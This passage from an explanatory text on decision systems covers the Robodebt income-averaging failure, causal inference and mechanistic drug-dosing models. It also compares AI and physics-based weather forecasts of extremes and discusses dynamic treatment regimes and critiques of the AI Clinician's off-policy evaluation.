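She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the rule charges her $2,275. Averaging gives the right fortnightly income only if earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, argues on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for many people who do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

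The government had several chances to stop the scheme. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected the practice in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. It raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

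Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the final report in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the report's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and describes many other ways the scheme failed the public.

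The checks on the heating grant would have caught this rule. Staff who looked for its legal authority would have found that the law did not allow averaging, and a test on one person who had worked for half the year would have produced a false debt. Formally verifying the arithmetic would not have helped, because software can average incomes correctly and still apply an unlawful rule. The tribunal's decisions should also have led the government to change the rule for everybody, since most people never appeal.

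### Objections to rules

A tiny difference in the facts can reverse a rule-based decision, which is why critics call rules brittle. A pensioner with an income of $20,000 gets the whole heating grant, while one with $20,001 gets nothing. The city can soften this cutoff by reducing the grant gradually, for example by 50 cents for every dollar above the limit. A sharp boundary is desirable in other settings, such as railway signalling, where a train must either be cleared to proceed or not.

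Rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a pensioner's income exceeds the limit only because an insurer paid for repairs after a kitchen fire. An exception route lets a caseworker set the rule aside after recording a reason and getting a colleague's approval. If 60 of the year's 80 exceptions involve insurance payments, the city should add a row for them. The rules probably do not suit the decision if a third of all applicants need an exception.

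A harder objection is that rules take away discretion, an official's freedom to judge each case. Bae's study includes an example from Germany, where insurers decide whether hospitals perform certain procedures often enough to keep offering them. The insurers must judge whether they have "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital, which no numerical threshold can capture. Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the required volume that kept their permission rose from 34% to 64%.

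Those figures support both sides. A fixed threshold would have excluded hospitals whose circumstances deserved consideration, but under discretion a hospital's chances may have depended on the year the insurers assessed it. A decision table can allow some discretion by having a named official answer the question that needs judgement, record the reasons and leave the remaining steps to the rules.

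A right of appeal to a person helps only if successful appeals also change faulty rules. The city might suspend a row after three successful appeals on the same ground and send the affected cases to staff until it has reviewed the row. It should also give every rule a review date, because an outdated provision can easily remain in use. Korea's official legal database still prints a 2014 provision beneath the current decree, although the provision stopped applying in 2018. If the review of a benefit rule is overdue, new cases could go to staff, but a railway must keep its safety rules in force until it has tested their replacements.

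## Building a model on known causes or physical laws

To judge whether a drug saves lives, a hospital has to estimate how patients would fare with and without it, often from records that reflect doctors' earlier choices. It cannot settle the question by writing a rule, as a benefits office can when deciding who qualifies for a grant. A structure-grounded model suits questions like the hospital's because its form comes from known causes or physical laws, such as the law that a drug entering the body must leave it, break down or stay there.

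### Seeing and doing

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. For a drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients, it has three arrows:

- **Severity → Drug:** doctors prescribe the drug more often in severe cases.
- **Severity → Death:** severely ill patients die more often.
- **Drug → Death:** this is the effect the hospital wants to measure.

Severity is therefore a confounder. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This diagram, for example, has no arrow from income to the drug, so the analyst is assuming that richer patients are no more likely to get it.

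Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill.

| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| **All** | **100** | **25 (25%)** | **100** | **16 (16%)** |

Patients given the drug did better than untreated patients in both the severe and the mild group. Their overall death rate was still higher, at 25% against 16% for untreated patients. This comparison is misleading because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill, compared with only 20 of the 100 untreated ones.

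The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word "do" to separate two quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Seeing:** P(death | drug) is the death rate among patients who happened to get the drug.
- **Doing:** P(death | do(drug)) is the death rate if doctors gave the drug to everyone.

If severity is the only confounder, the analyst can calculate the "doing" rate by adjustment. This means taking the death rate at each level of severity and weighting it by that level's share of all patients:

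P(death | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(death | drug, severity = s) × P(severity = s)

- **With the drug:** 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%
- **Without the drug:** 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The drug therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. The raw rates are still correct as forecasts. An insurer who knew only that a patient had taken the drug would be right to expect a 25% risk of death, but if doctors withheld the drug because of that figure, more patients would die.

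### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for more variables does not always help. Suppose the drug saves lives partly by raising dangerously low blood pressure. Comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment would leave part of the drug's benefit out of the estimate. Analysts should therefore not adjust for anything the drug changes.

Adjustment can also create an association that did not exist. For example, a hospital might admit people with either a serious infection or a broken leg, two conditions that are unrelated in the general population. Nearly every inpatient without a broken leg then has an infection, so broken legs seem to protect against infection. A dataset that contains only inpatients has this false association even before anyone analyses it.

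Predictive algorithms select inputs for accuracy rather than for their causal role. Blood pressure after treatment is an excellent input for forecasting death, so an algorithm optimized for accuracy will use it. An input's effect on accuracy doesn't show whether it is a confounder or a result of the treatment, so the analyst needs knowledge of the causes to tell which it is.

### The assumptions behind an estimate

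In a 2025 comment, *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that developers of decision systems rely on causal assumptions even when they never state them. Someone who acts whenever a risk score passes a threshold, for example, usually assumes either that the action leaves the outcome unchanged or that its effect at each level of risk is already known. The comment lists three common assumptions for estimating an effect from records:

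- **Unconfoundedness:** no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.
- **No interference:** one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome.

Positivity would fail in the example if doctors had given the drug to all 100 severe patients. The hospital would then have no untreated severe patients from whom to calculate the 40% death rate that the comparison needs. Vaccines break the assumption of no interference because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours.

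Statisticians call an effect identifiable if these assumptions and the available data together determine it. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of an identifiable effect more precise, but it cannot make an effect identifiable. Kern and colleagues give the example of a public agency with millions of case records, which rarely contain the detailed reasons why caseworkers helped one person and not another. Collecting ten times as many of these records would not supply the missing reasons.

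They consider causal reasoning mandatory when decisions affect safety, health or legal outcomes, and treat assumptions that nobody can verify as a red flag against using a system. They accept that causal claims can do harm when the assumptions are guesswork. A company that overlooks seasonal trends may credit a promotion with sales that would have happened anyway. Applied strictly, their standard would rule out nearly every estimate from ordinary records, since nobody can prove that no hidden confounder exists. It is more practical to ask how large a hidden confounder would have to be to change the decision.

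### Imitating a trial

Many misleading studies of records go wrong before any adjustment, because analysts compare groups that no trial would have compared. Target trial emulation prevents this by having analysts write the plan of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then follow it as closely as the records allow.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Who can take part | Patients alive on the third morning after admission who have not had the drug |
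| Treatments | Start the drug that day, or do not start it that day |
| Assignment | A trial would use chance; the analysts adjust for severity, age and other illnesses recorded before that morning |
| Start of follow-up | The third morning, for everyone |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days |
| Comparison | Patients stay in the group that matches their treatment on the third day, even if they start the drug later |

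A useless drug can look effective if follow-up starts before patients could receive it. Suppose 200 equally ill patients enter hospital and 20 die in the first two days, before anyone is treated. On the third day, doctors give 90 of the remaining 180 a drug that does nothing, and nine patients in each half later die. An analyst who compares patients who ever got the drug with those who never did finds death rates of 9 in 90 (10%) and 29 in 110 (26%). The drug seems to prevent more than half of deaths, but only because patients had to survive two days to receive it. If the analyst starts counting on the third morning, the death rate is 9 in 90 in both groups.

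Emulating a trial fixes errors of design, but it does not randomize treatment. If doctors chose treatments based on something missing from the records, even a perfectly planned emulation will still give a biased answer.

### What if the diagram is wrong?

Critics correctly point out that nobody can fully test a causal diagram. For example, if patients who take a drug die less often than those who don't, the same data can fit a diagram in which the drug works and another in which a hidden cause explains the whole difference. But analysts can test parts of a diagram and measure how much their conclusions depend on the parts they can't test.

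One test uses a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. A flu vaccine, for example, cannot prevent deaths in a month when no flu is circulating. If vaccinated people still die less often that month, they were probably healthier to begin with, and the analyst should distrust a similar difference in winter. A negative control that shows no difference is reassuring only if the suspected confounder would have affected it too.

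Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the hospital's doctors tend to withhold the drug from frail patients but do not record frailty. Untreated patients would then die more often partly because they are frail, which would make the drug look better than it is. If frailty adds the same risk with and without the drug, the error is that added risk multiplied by the difference in the proportion of frail patients between the untreated and treated groups.

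| Extra risk of death from frailty | Extra share of frail patients among the untreated | Error | Benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 1 point | 6.5 points |
| 15 points | 20 points | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| 25 points | 30 points | 7.5 points | None |

Doctors can judge whether the bottom row is plausible. If they think frailty was at most 10 points more common among untreated patients, even a 25-point risk from frailty would leave a benefit of 5 points. The hospital could also ask doctors to record frailty for a few months to replace the guess with a measurement.

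Analysts can also drop the assumption about confounders altogether and calculate bounds, a range that must contain the true effect. Of the 200 patients, 25 of the 100 who took the drug died, and nobody knows how many of the 100 untreated patients would have died with it. The death rate if everyone took the drug is therefore between 25 in 200 (12.5%) and 125 in 200 (62.5%). By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody took it is between 8% and 58%. The drug could prevent as many as 45.5 deaths per 100 patients or cause as many as 54.5.

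This range is too wide to guide a prescription, but it shows how much of the 7.5-point estimate comes from assumptions. Each further assumption narrows the range. For example, if pharmacologists are sure that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the range shrinks to between 0 and 45.5 deaths prevented.

A randomised trial removes the arrow from severity to the drug, because chance decides who gets treatment. Kern and colleagues note that randomised data are rare in high-stakes settings, where experiments may be impractical or unethical. A hospital might still randomise the patients for whom its doctors are undecided, and compare the result with the records-based estimate for the same kind of patient. Agreement would support the diagram for those patients, but not necessarily for the most severely ill. Where randomisation is impossible, a policy that began at different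 times in different regions sometimes provides a natural experiment.

### Physical laws and drug doses

A causal diagram specifies which things affect which, but usually leaves the data to determine by how much. A mechanistic model goes further and specifies the equations by which a process works. Many such models start from a conservation law, which holds that a quantity such as mass or energy does not appear or vanish. For a drug that a patient receives through a drip, the law gives:

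change in the amount of drug in the body per hour = dose rate − clearance × concentration

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. The concentration rises until the drug leaves as fast as it enters, a state that pharmacologists call steady state. The change is then zero, so:

steady-state concentration = dose rate / clearance

A patient who receives 20 mg of a drug an hour and has a clearance of 4 litres an hour reaches a concentration of 20 / 4 = 5 mg per litre. If kidney disease halves another patient's clearance to 2 litres an hour, the same dose leads to 10 mg per litre, which may be toxic. By the same equation, reducing that patient's dose to 10 mg an hour would bring the concentration down to 5 mg per litre.

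A doctor can make this calculation without having seen a patient with a clearance of 2, because the physical law still holds there. A decision tree fitted to patients with clearances between 3.5 and 6 would give the kidney patient the same forecast as the nearest patients in its data, about 20 / 3.5 = 5.7 mg per litre, however badly the kidneys worked.

The equation also contains an assumption that is not a law, namely that clearance stays the same at every dose. The liver breaks down some drugs, such as the epilepsy medicine phenytoin, with enzymes that can work only so fast. For such drugs:

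steady-state concentration = K × dose rate / (maximum rate − dose rate)

K is the concentration at which the enzymes work at half their maximum rate. With a maximum of 25 mg an hour and K of 1.25 mg per litre, a dose of 20 mg an hour again gives a concentration of 5 mg per litre. Raising the dose by a fifth, to 24 mg an hour, gives 1.25 × 24 / 1 = 30 mg per litre, whereas the simple equation predicts 6. Both equations obey conservation of mass. Anyone who relies on a mechanistic model outside the range of its data should therefore ask which parts are physical laws and which are assumptions made for convenience.

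### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers test a mechanistic model in steps, starting by stating what quantity it must predict, for which cases and how accurately. For the drip, the model might have to predict the concentration to within 20% of the true value in patients with kidney disease.

Verification then checks that the computer solves the equations correctly, whether or not they are the right equations. For example, engineers can compare the program's answer with an exact solution. If the drug is given at 20 mg an hour, spreads through 40 litres of fluid and is cleared at 4 litres an hour, its exact concentration after 10 hours is 3.16 mg per litre. A simple program that moves forward in one-hour steps gets 3.26, and one that uses half-hour steps gets 3.21. Halving the step roughly halves the error, as it should for this method. If the error did not shrink, the engineers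 would look for a bug.

To validate the model, the hospital compares its predictions with blood concentrations measured in patients whose data were not used to fit it. These patients should resemble those the model will be used for. Testing only healthy volunteers would not reveal that the model fails in kidney disease, and testing only low doses would not reveal that enzymes reach their limit at high ones.

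The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. If a blood test shows only that a patient's clearance is between 1.5 and 2.5 litres an hour, a dose of 10 mg an hour could lead to a blood concentration of 4 to 6.7 mg per litre, which is acceptable if the drug becomes toxic at 8. At 20 mg an hour the range is 8 to 13.3, so the doctor should not give that dose. Both ranges assume that the equation is right, so engineers should also run any rival equation that fits the measurements and report how far the answers differ.

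### Physics and learning in weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much building in physical laws helps a model, because physics-based and learned models forecast the same weather and anyone can check the forecasts within days. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network fitted to past weather, usually to ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model.

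AI weather models are now more accurate than physics-based ones in most conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables. But people need warnings most when the weather is unlike anything in the past data, which is also when physical laws ought to help most.

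### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every training sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, about a quarter of the data, and trained the AI model FourCastNet from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they also trained versions on all the data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They then tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

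Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. In ERA5, the central pressure of the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained with strong storms forecast this fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them barely forecast pressures below 980, and it predicted that storms that were strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so an average score would not have revealed the fault.

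The result was better when the researchers removed strong storms from only the Atlantic. A model trained with strong Pacific storms still forecast that the Atlantic storms would intensify. An AI model may therefore be able to forecast a storm without precedent in one region if similar storms have happened elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which is older than today's best, and compared it with ERA5 rather than with physics-based forecasts. Their experiment shows that the model failed to extrapolate, but not how much better a physics-based model would have done. Near the storm's centre, even the version trained on all the data broke a basic physical balance between pressure and wind, yet it forecast strong storms far better than the version trained without them, so forcing the model to maintain that balance might not make up for missing examples.

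### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared physics-based and AI weather models directly in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each place on land and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and looked for readings in 2020 that went beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of these.

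They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's physics-based model HRES. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths. Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts could not go far beyond the old record at each place.

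In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that much of this gap came from how the models were compared. Developers had trained the AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C and a 70% chance of reaching 34°C, and the local record is 38°C. The average is 35.8°C, so even a model that estimated these chances perfectly would miss the record if the day reached 40°C. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would sometimes forecast 40°C. Comparing the models only on days when records fell therefore favours HRES.

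Zhang and colleagues had partly guarded against this by also selecting cases in which the forecasts, rather than the observations, broke the record, and HRES still did better. But weather services usually work with probabilities, which they estimate from an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts break the record, the estimated chance is 30%. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because developers train them on the same history.

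Wessel and colleagues tested that expectation for heat in 2022. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction, to two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise.

| Forecasts of heat records | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
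|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles also gave more trustworthy probabilities. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted, and about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

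The choice of reference data affects this result. Wessel and colleagues judged the forecasts against ECMWF's temperature estimates. Only 51% of the heat records in ERA5 are also records in these estimates, and only 40% of the records in these estimates are also records in ERA5. Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. To resolve this disagreement, the team used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. Both AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

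*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) also supports the criticism. It scores each model after applying the best possible statistical correction to its forecasts, and GraphCast then beats HRES for every variable and type of record considered. Forecasters could not have known that correction in advance, so the result measures the information in a forecast rather than how useful it was when it was issued.

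For heat, the newer evidence favours AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble of 2022, whose resolution ECMWF has since increased. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and their results do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. A local heat record is also an easier test than the one Sun and colleagues used, because the same temperature may be common elsewhere in the training data.

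### Hurricane paths and wind speeds

A hurricane forecast must get both the storm's path and its strength right. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. They could score the paths of 41 storms from the 2025 season. For about 90% of these, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did.

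Both AI models in the 2025 comparison underestimated the strongest winds in the first part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models reproduced how wind strengthens as pressure falls, without being given an equation for that relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that had happened, so they did not measure how often each model forecasts a hurricane that never forms. They also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the AI ensembles tested.

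The weak winds in learned forecasts may be due more to the training data than to learning itself. Google DeepMind trained a specialised model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on an expert database of past cyclones. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that the model gives, on average, about one more day's notice of a storm's path, strength and wind structure than other leading models. It can also generate up to 1,000 scenarios, which makes a rare but devastating storm more likely to appear among them. ECMWF has tried a smaller remedy, which Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

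Results from live forecasting were similar. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's storm paths more accurately than any other public model or the official American forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the AI model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle.

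An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a town can therefore reasonably rely on an opaque model to forecast a hurricane's path, because the decision requires a forecast, evacuating does not change the hurricane, and the model can be tested on many past storms. The case is weaker for a storm stronger than any on record, because the model has not been tested on one. A physics-based forecast is worth having as a second opinion for such a storm, and a large disagreement between the two forecasts is a reason to prepare for the worse outcome.

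A weather service also cannot simply switch off its physics-based system. Wessel and colleagues point out that most AI models start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that such a system produces. Some newer models work directly from observations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments keep funding both kinds of model and run them side by side.

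## Handling decisions that depend on order and timing

Treatment often involves several choices. A doctor prescribes a drug, sees how the patient responds and chooses again, and the first choice can change how well the remaining options work. An estimate of one drug's effect may be enough for a single choice, but in a sequence, ranking actions only by their immediate results can lead to the wrong first step.

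### Two drugs in two orders

Suppose doctors can start with drug A or drug B and switch to the other if the first does not help.

| Plan | Helped by the first drug | Helped by the second drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 of 100 | 10% of the other 40 = 4 | 64 |
| B, then A | 50 of 100 | 40% of the other 50 = 20 | 70 |

A model that predicts the response to the next drug will pick drug A. Its forecast is correct, but starting with drug B helps six more patients in every 100.

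The totals differ because a failed course of one drug changes how well the other works. For example, a failed course of A might leave an infection resistant to B as well. If each patient's response to each drug were fixed, the order would not matter, because both plans would help everyone who responds to at least one drug.

The better order can also depend on how quickly people need to recover. Starting with A helps more people straight away, which matters if the illness is painful or getting worse. If a late recovery is worth a fraction w of an early one, starting with A is worth 60 + 4w and starting with B is worth 50 + 20w, so B is the better start only if w is above 0.625.

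### Backward induction

Backward induction finds the best plan by solving the last decision first.

1. **Second decision:** If A has failed, the doctor can give B, which helps 10% of these patients, or stop. B is better, so reaching this point is worth 0.10. If B has failed, giving A is the better option, and reaching this point is worth 0.40.
2. **First decision:** Starting with A is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64. Starting with B is worth 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70, so the doctor should start with B.

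The resulting plan, "give B, and switch to A if B does not help", is a dynamic treatment regime. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines such a regime as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point. Each rule uses the patient's measurements and treatments so far to choose the next treatment. The optimal regime is the one that would produce the best average outcome if everyone followed it.

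For K decisions, backward induction uses two quantities:

- **Q<sub>j</sub>(history, a)** is the expected final outcome if the patient gets treatment a at decision j and the best treatments afterwards.
- **V<sub>j</sub>(history)** is the highest value of Q<sub>j</sub> over the available treatments.

At the last decision, Q is the average outcome among patients with that history and treatment. At each earlier decision, Q is the average V at the next decision. Q-learning estimates Q and V from data. It fits a model for the last decision, uses that model to calculate each patient's V, and then fits the model for the previous decision.

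An error at a late stage therefore spreads to earlier ones (*Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, 2025). If B actually helped 30% of patients after A failed, starting with A would be worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72, and A would be the right start, as it would at any rate above 25%. Few patients may reach a late stage, so analysts should check how far its estimates could move before the first choice changes.

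### Acting now or waiting for a better score

An organisation may also have to decide when to act. Waiting for more observations usually improves a forecast, but some people suffer the bad outcome in the meantime.

Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000 struggling tenants each have a 20% chance of losing their home in any month, and the other 900 each have a 1% chance. The city can fully protect 50 tenants. Using a rough score available today, it would give 30 of the 50 places to high-risk tenants. A perfect score would not be ready for six months, and by then only about 26 high-risk tenants would still have their homes. Over a year, acting now would prevent about 30 evictions, while waiting would prevent about 21. If the perfect score were ready in three months, waiting would prevent about 43.

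*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies this trade-off mathematically. In its model, even the ranking of the remaining people can get worse as individual predictions improve, because those at highest risk are the easiest to identify and the first to drop out. Waiting is harder to justify when risks differ widely or when the organisation can help many people.

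### When treatment changes a later confounder

Adjusting for a confounder works for a single decision, but it can fail when an earlier treatment has changed that confounder. Suppose doctors can give a drug on two days. Low blood pressure on the second day makes both a second dose and death more likely, so analysts need to adjust for it. But the first dose helps prevent low blood pressure, so adjusting for it hides part of that dose's benefit.

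In an invented example, doctors give the first dose to 1,000 of 2,000 similar patients, chosen at random. On the second day, 20% of the treated patients have low blood pressure, compared with 60% of the untreated ones. Doctors then give the drug to 80% of patients with low blood pressure and 20% of the rest. The first dose affects survival only through blood pressure, and the death rates are as follows:

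| Blood pressure on day 2 | With the second dose | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% |
| Normal | 5% | 10% |

An analyst who wants to compare treatment on both days with no treatment could get three different answers.

| Method | Deaths if treated on both days | Deaths if never treated | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.5% | 18.2% | 0.7 points |
| Ordinary adjustment | 15% | 22% | 7 points |
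| Following each plan through | 10% | 28% | 18 points |

Ordinary adjustment assumes that 40% of patients, the average across all 2,000, have low blood pressure under either plan. The last row uses the share of patients who would have low blood pressure under each plan. With treatment on both days, the death rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Without treatment, it is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

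This method is called g-computation. Inverse-probability weighting gets the same result by counting each patient in proportion to how unusual their treatment was. Patients with low blood pressure had an 80% chance of a second dose, so each one who got it counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 patients. Patients with normal blood pressure had a 20% chance, so each one who got it counts as five. Doubly robust methods combine a model of outcomes with a model of treatment choices, and can still work if one of the two is wrong.

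*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) points out that these methods and Q-learning typically assume the data include every shared cause of treatment and outcome at every stage. It instead calculates a range for a regime's outcome when some of these causes are hidden. The method works backwards through the stages and requires the hidden causes to be new at each stage, not carried over from earlier ones. A lasting trait such as frailty, which can influence every decision, generally violates that condition.

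### Trials that randomise more than once

In a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, researchers randomise treatment at two or more points for some or all participants. The later options can depend on how a person responded to the earlier ones. Randomising each choice removes the confounding that makes old records hard to use.

One such trial compared treatments for insomnia in 211 patients in Québec and Denver. According to *Effectiveness of Sequential Psychological and Medication Therapies for Insomnia Disorder*, 104 patients started with behavioural therapy and 107 with the sleeping pill zolpidem. *Effect of Psychological and Medication Therapies for Insomnia on Daytime Functions* reports that after six weeks, patients whose insomnia had gone into remission continued with maintenance therapy for 12 months. The others entered a second stage and received either a psychological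 therapy or a medicine.

Behavioural therapy and zolpidem had equivalent rates of response and remission as first treatments. A second treatment raised both rates among patients who had started with behavioural therapy, but not among those who had started with zolpidem. A trial that stopped after six weeks would have shown the two to be equivalent and missed the advantage of starting with therapy.

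*Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reviews a SMART on the disorder in which the order of treatments also mattered. Children who started the school year with behaviour therapy had fewer discipline referrals and disrupted class less than those who started with a low dose of medication, and starting with therapy cost less.

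A simple average can misrepresent the sequences in these trials. If only non-responders are randomised again, a responder has a one-in-two chance of following a given sequence and a non-responder has a one-in-four chance. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes* therefore gives responders a weight of 2 and non-responders a weight of 4.

Not every SMART provides strong evidence about whole sequences. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* found that only 14 trials (17.5%) had comparing whole sequences as their primary aim. Most focused on a single stage, so they may have too few participants to detect differences between whole sequences.

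### The AI Clinician

Researchers have also tried to learn treatment regimes from hospital records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the actions that lead to the highest long-term reward. The resulting AI Clinician recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

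The team used 17,083 intensive-care admissions and divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks. The AI Clinician sorted each block into one of 750 patient states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. On records from other hospitals, the AI Clinician's plan had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

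No patient had been treated by the AI Clinician, so the team had to estimate its results from patients treated by doctors. This is called off-policy evaluation. The team used a form of importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of (chance that the plan chooses the dose given / chance that doctors choose it)

If the plan recommends exactly one dose in each state, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight zero. If doctors' doses match the plan 70% of the time, independently at each step, about 1% of patients (0.7¹³) match it through all 13 steps and count towards the estimate.

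Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had found this problem a few months earlier. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's authors and used a similar model and the same database. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted toward the estimates, and they had unusually short stays. One estimate ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other plan, because the only patients included in it had needed neither.

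They also showed why fewer deaths among patients whose doses matched a plan's recommendations are weak evidence for the plan. Plans that recommended random doses or no treatment produced similar patterns, with the fewest deaths where the actual dose was closest to the recommended one. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a plan that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses survivors received.

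Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs also usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment in the AI Clinician's published results. They argued that four-hour blocks were too long. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the record may suggest that doctors gave the drug to someone with normal blood pressure. Their re-creation of the system recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

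Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use. They pointed out that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, so it could not show how the original behaved. They also argued that a bias towards untreated, healthier patients could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. These replies are fair, but if an evaluation method can rank giving no treatment above the care patients actually received, its results are still weak evidence for any plan it favours.

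### Learned treatment plans since 2018

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a similar problem when testing learned plans for preventing blood clots on records of 44,894 stroke patients. One plan seemed better than the doctors' choices by 0.0101 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for hidden confounders. But the reward partly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. After Rhee removed the part of the reward that initial severity could predict, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

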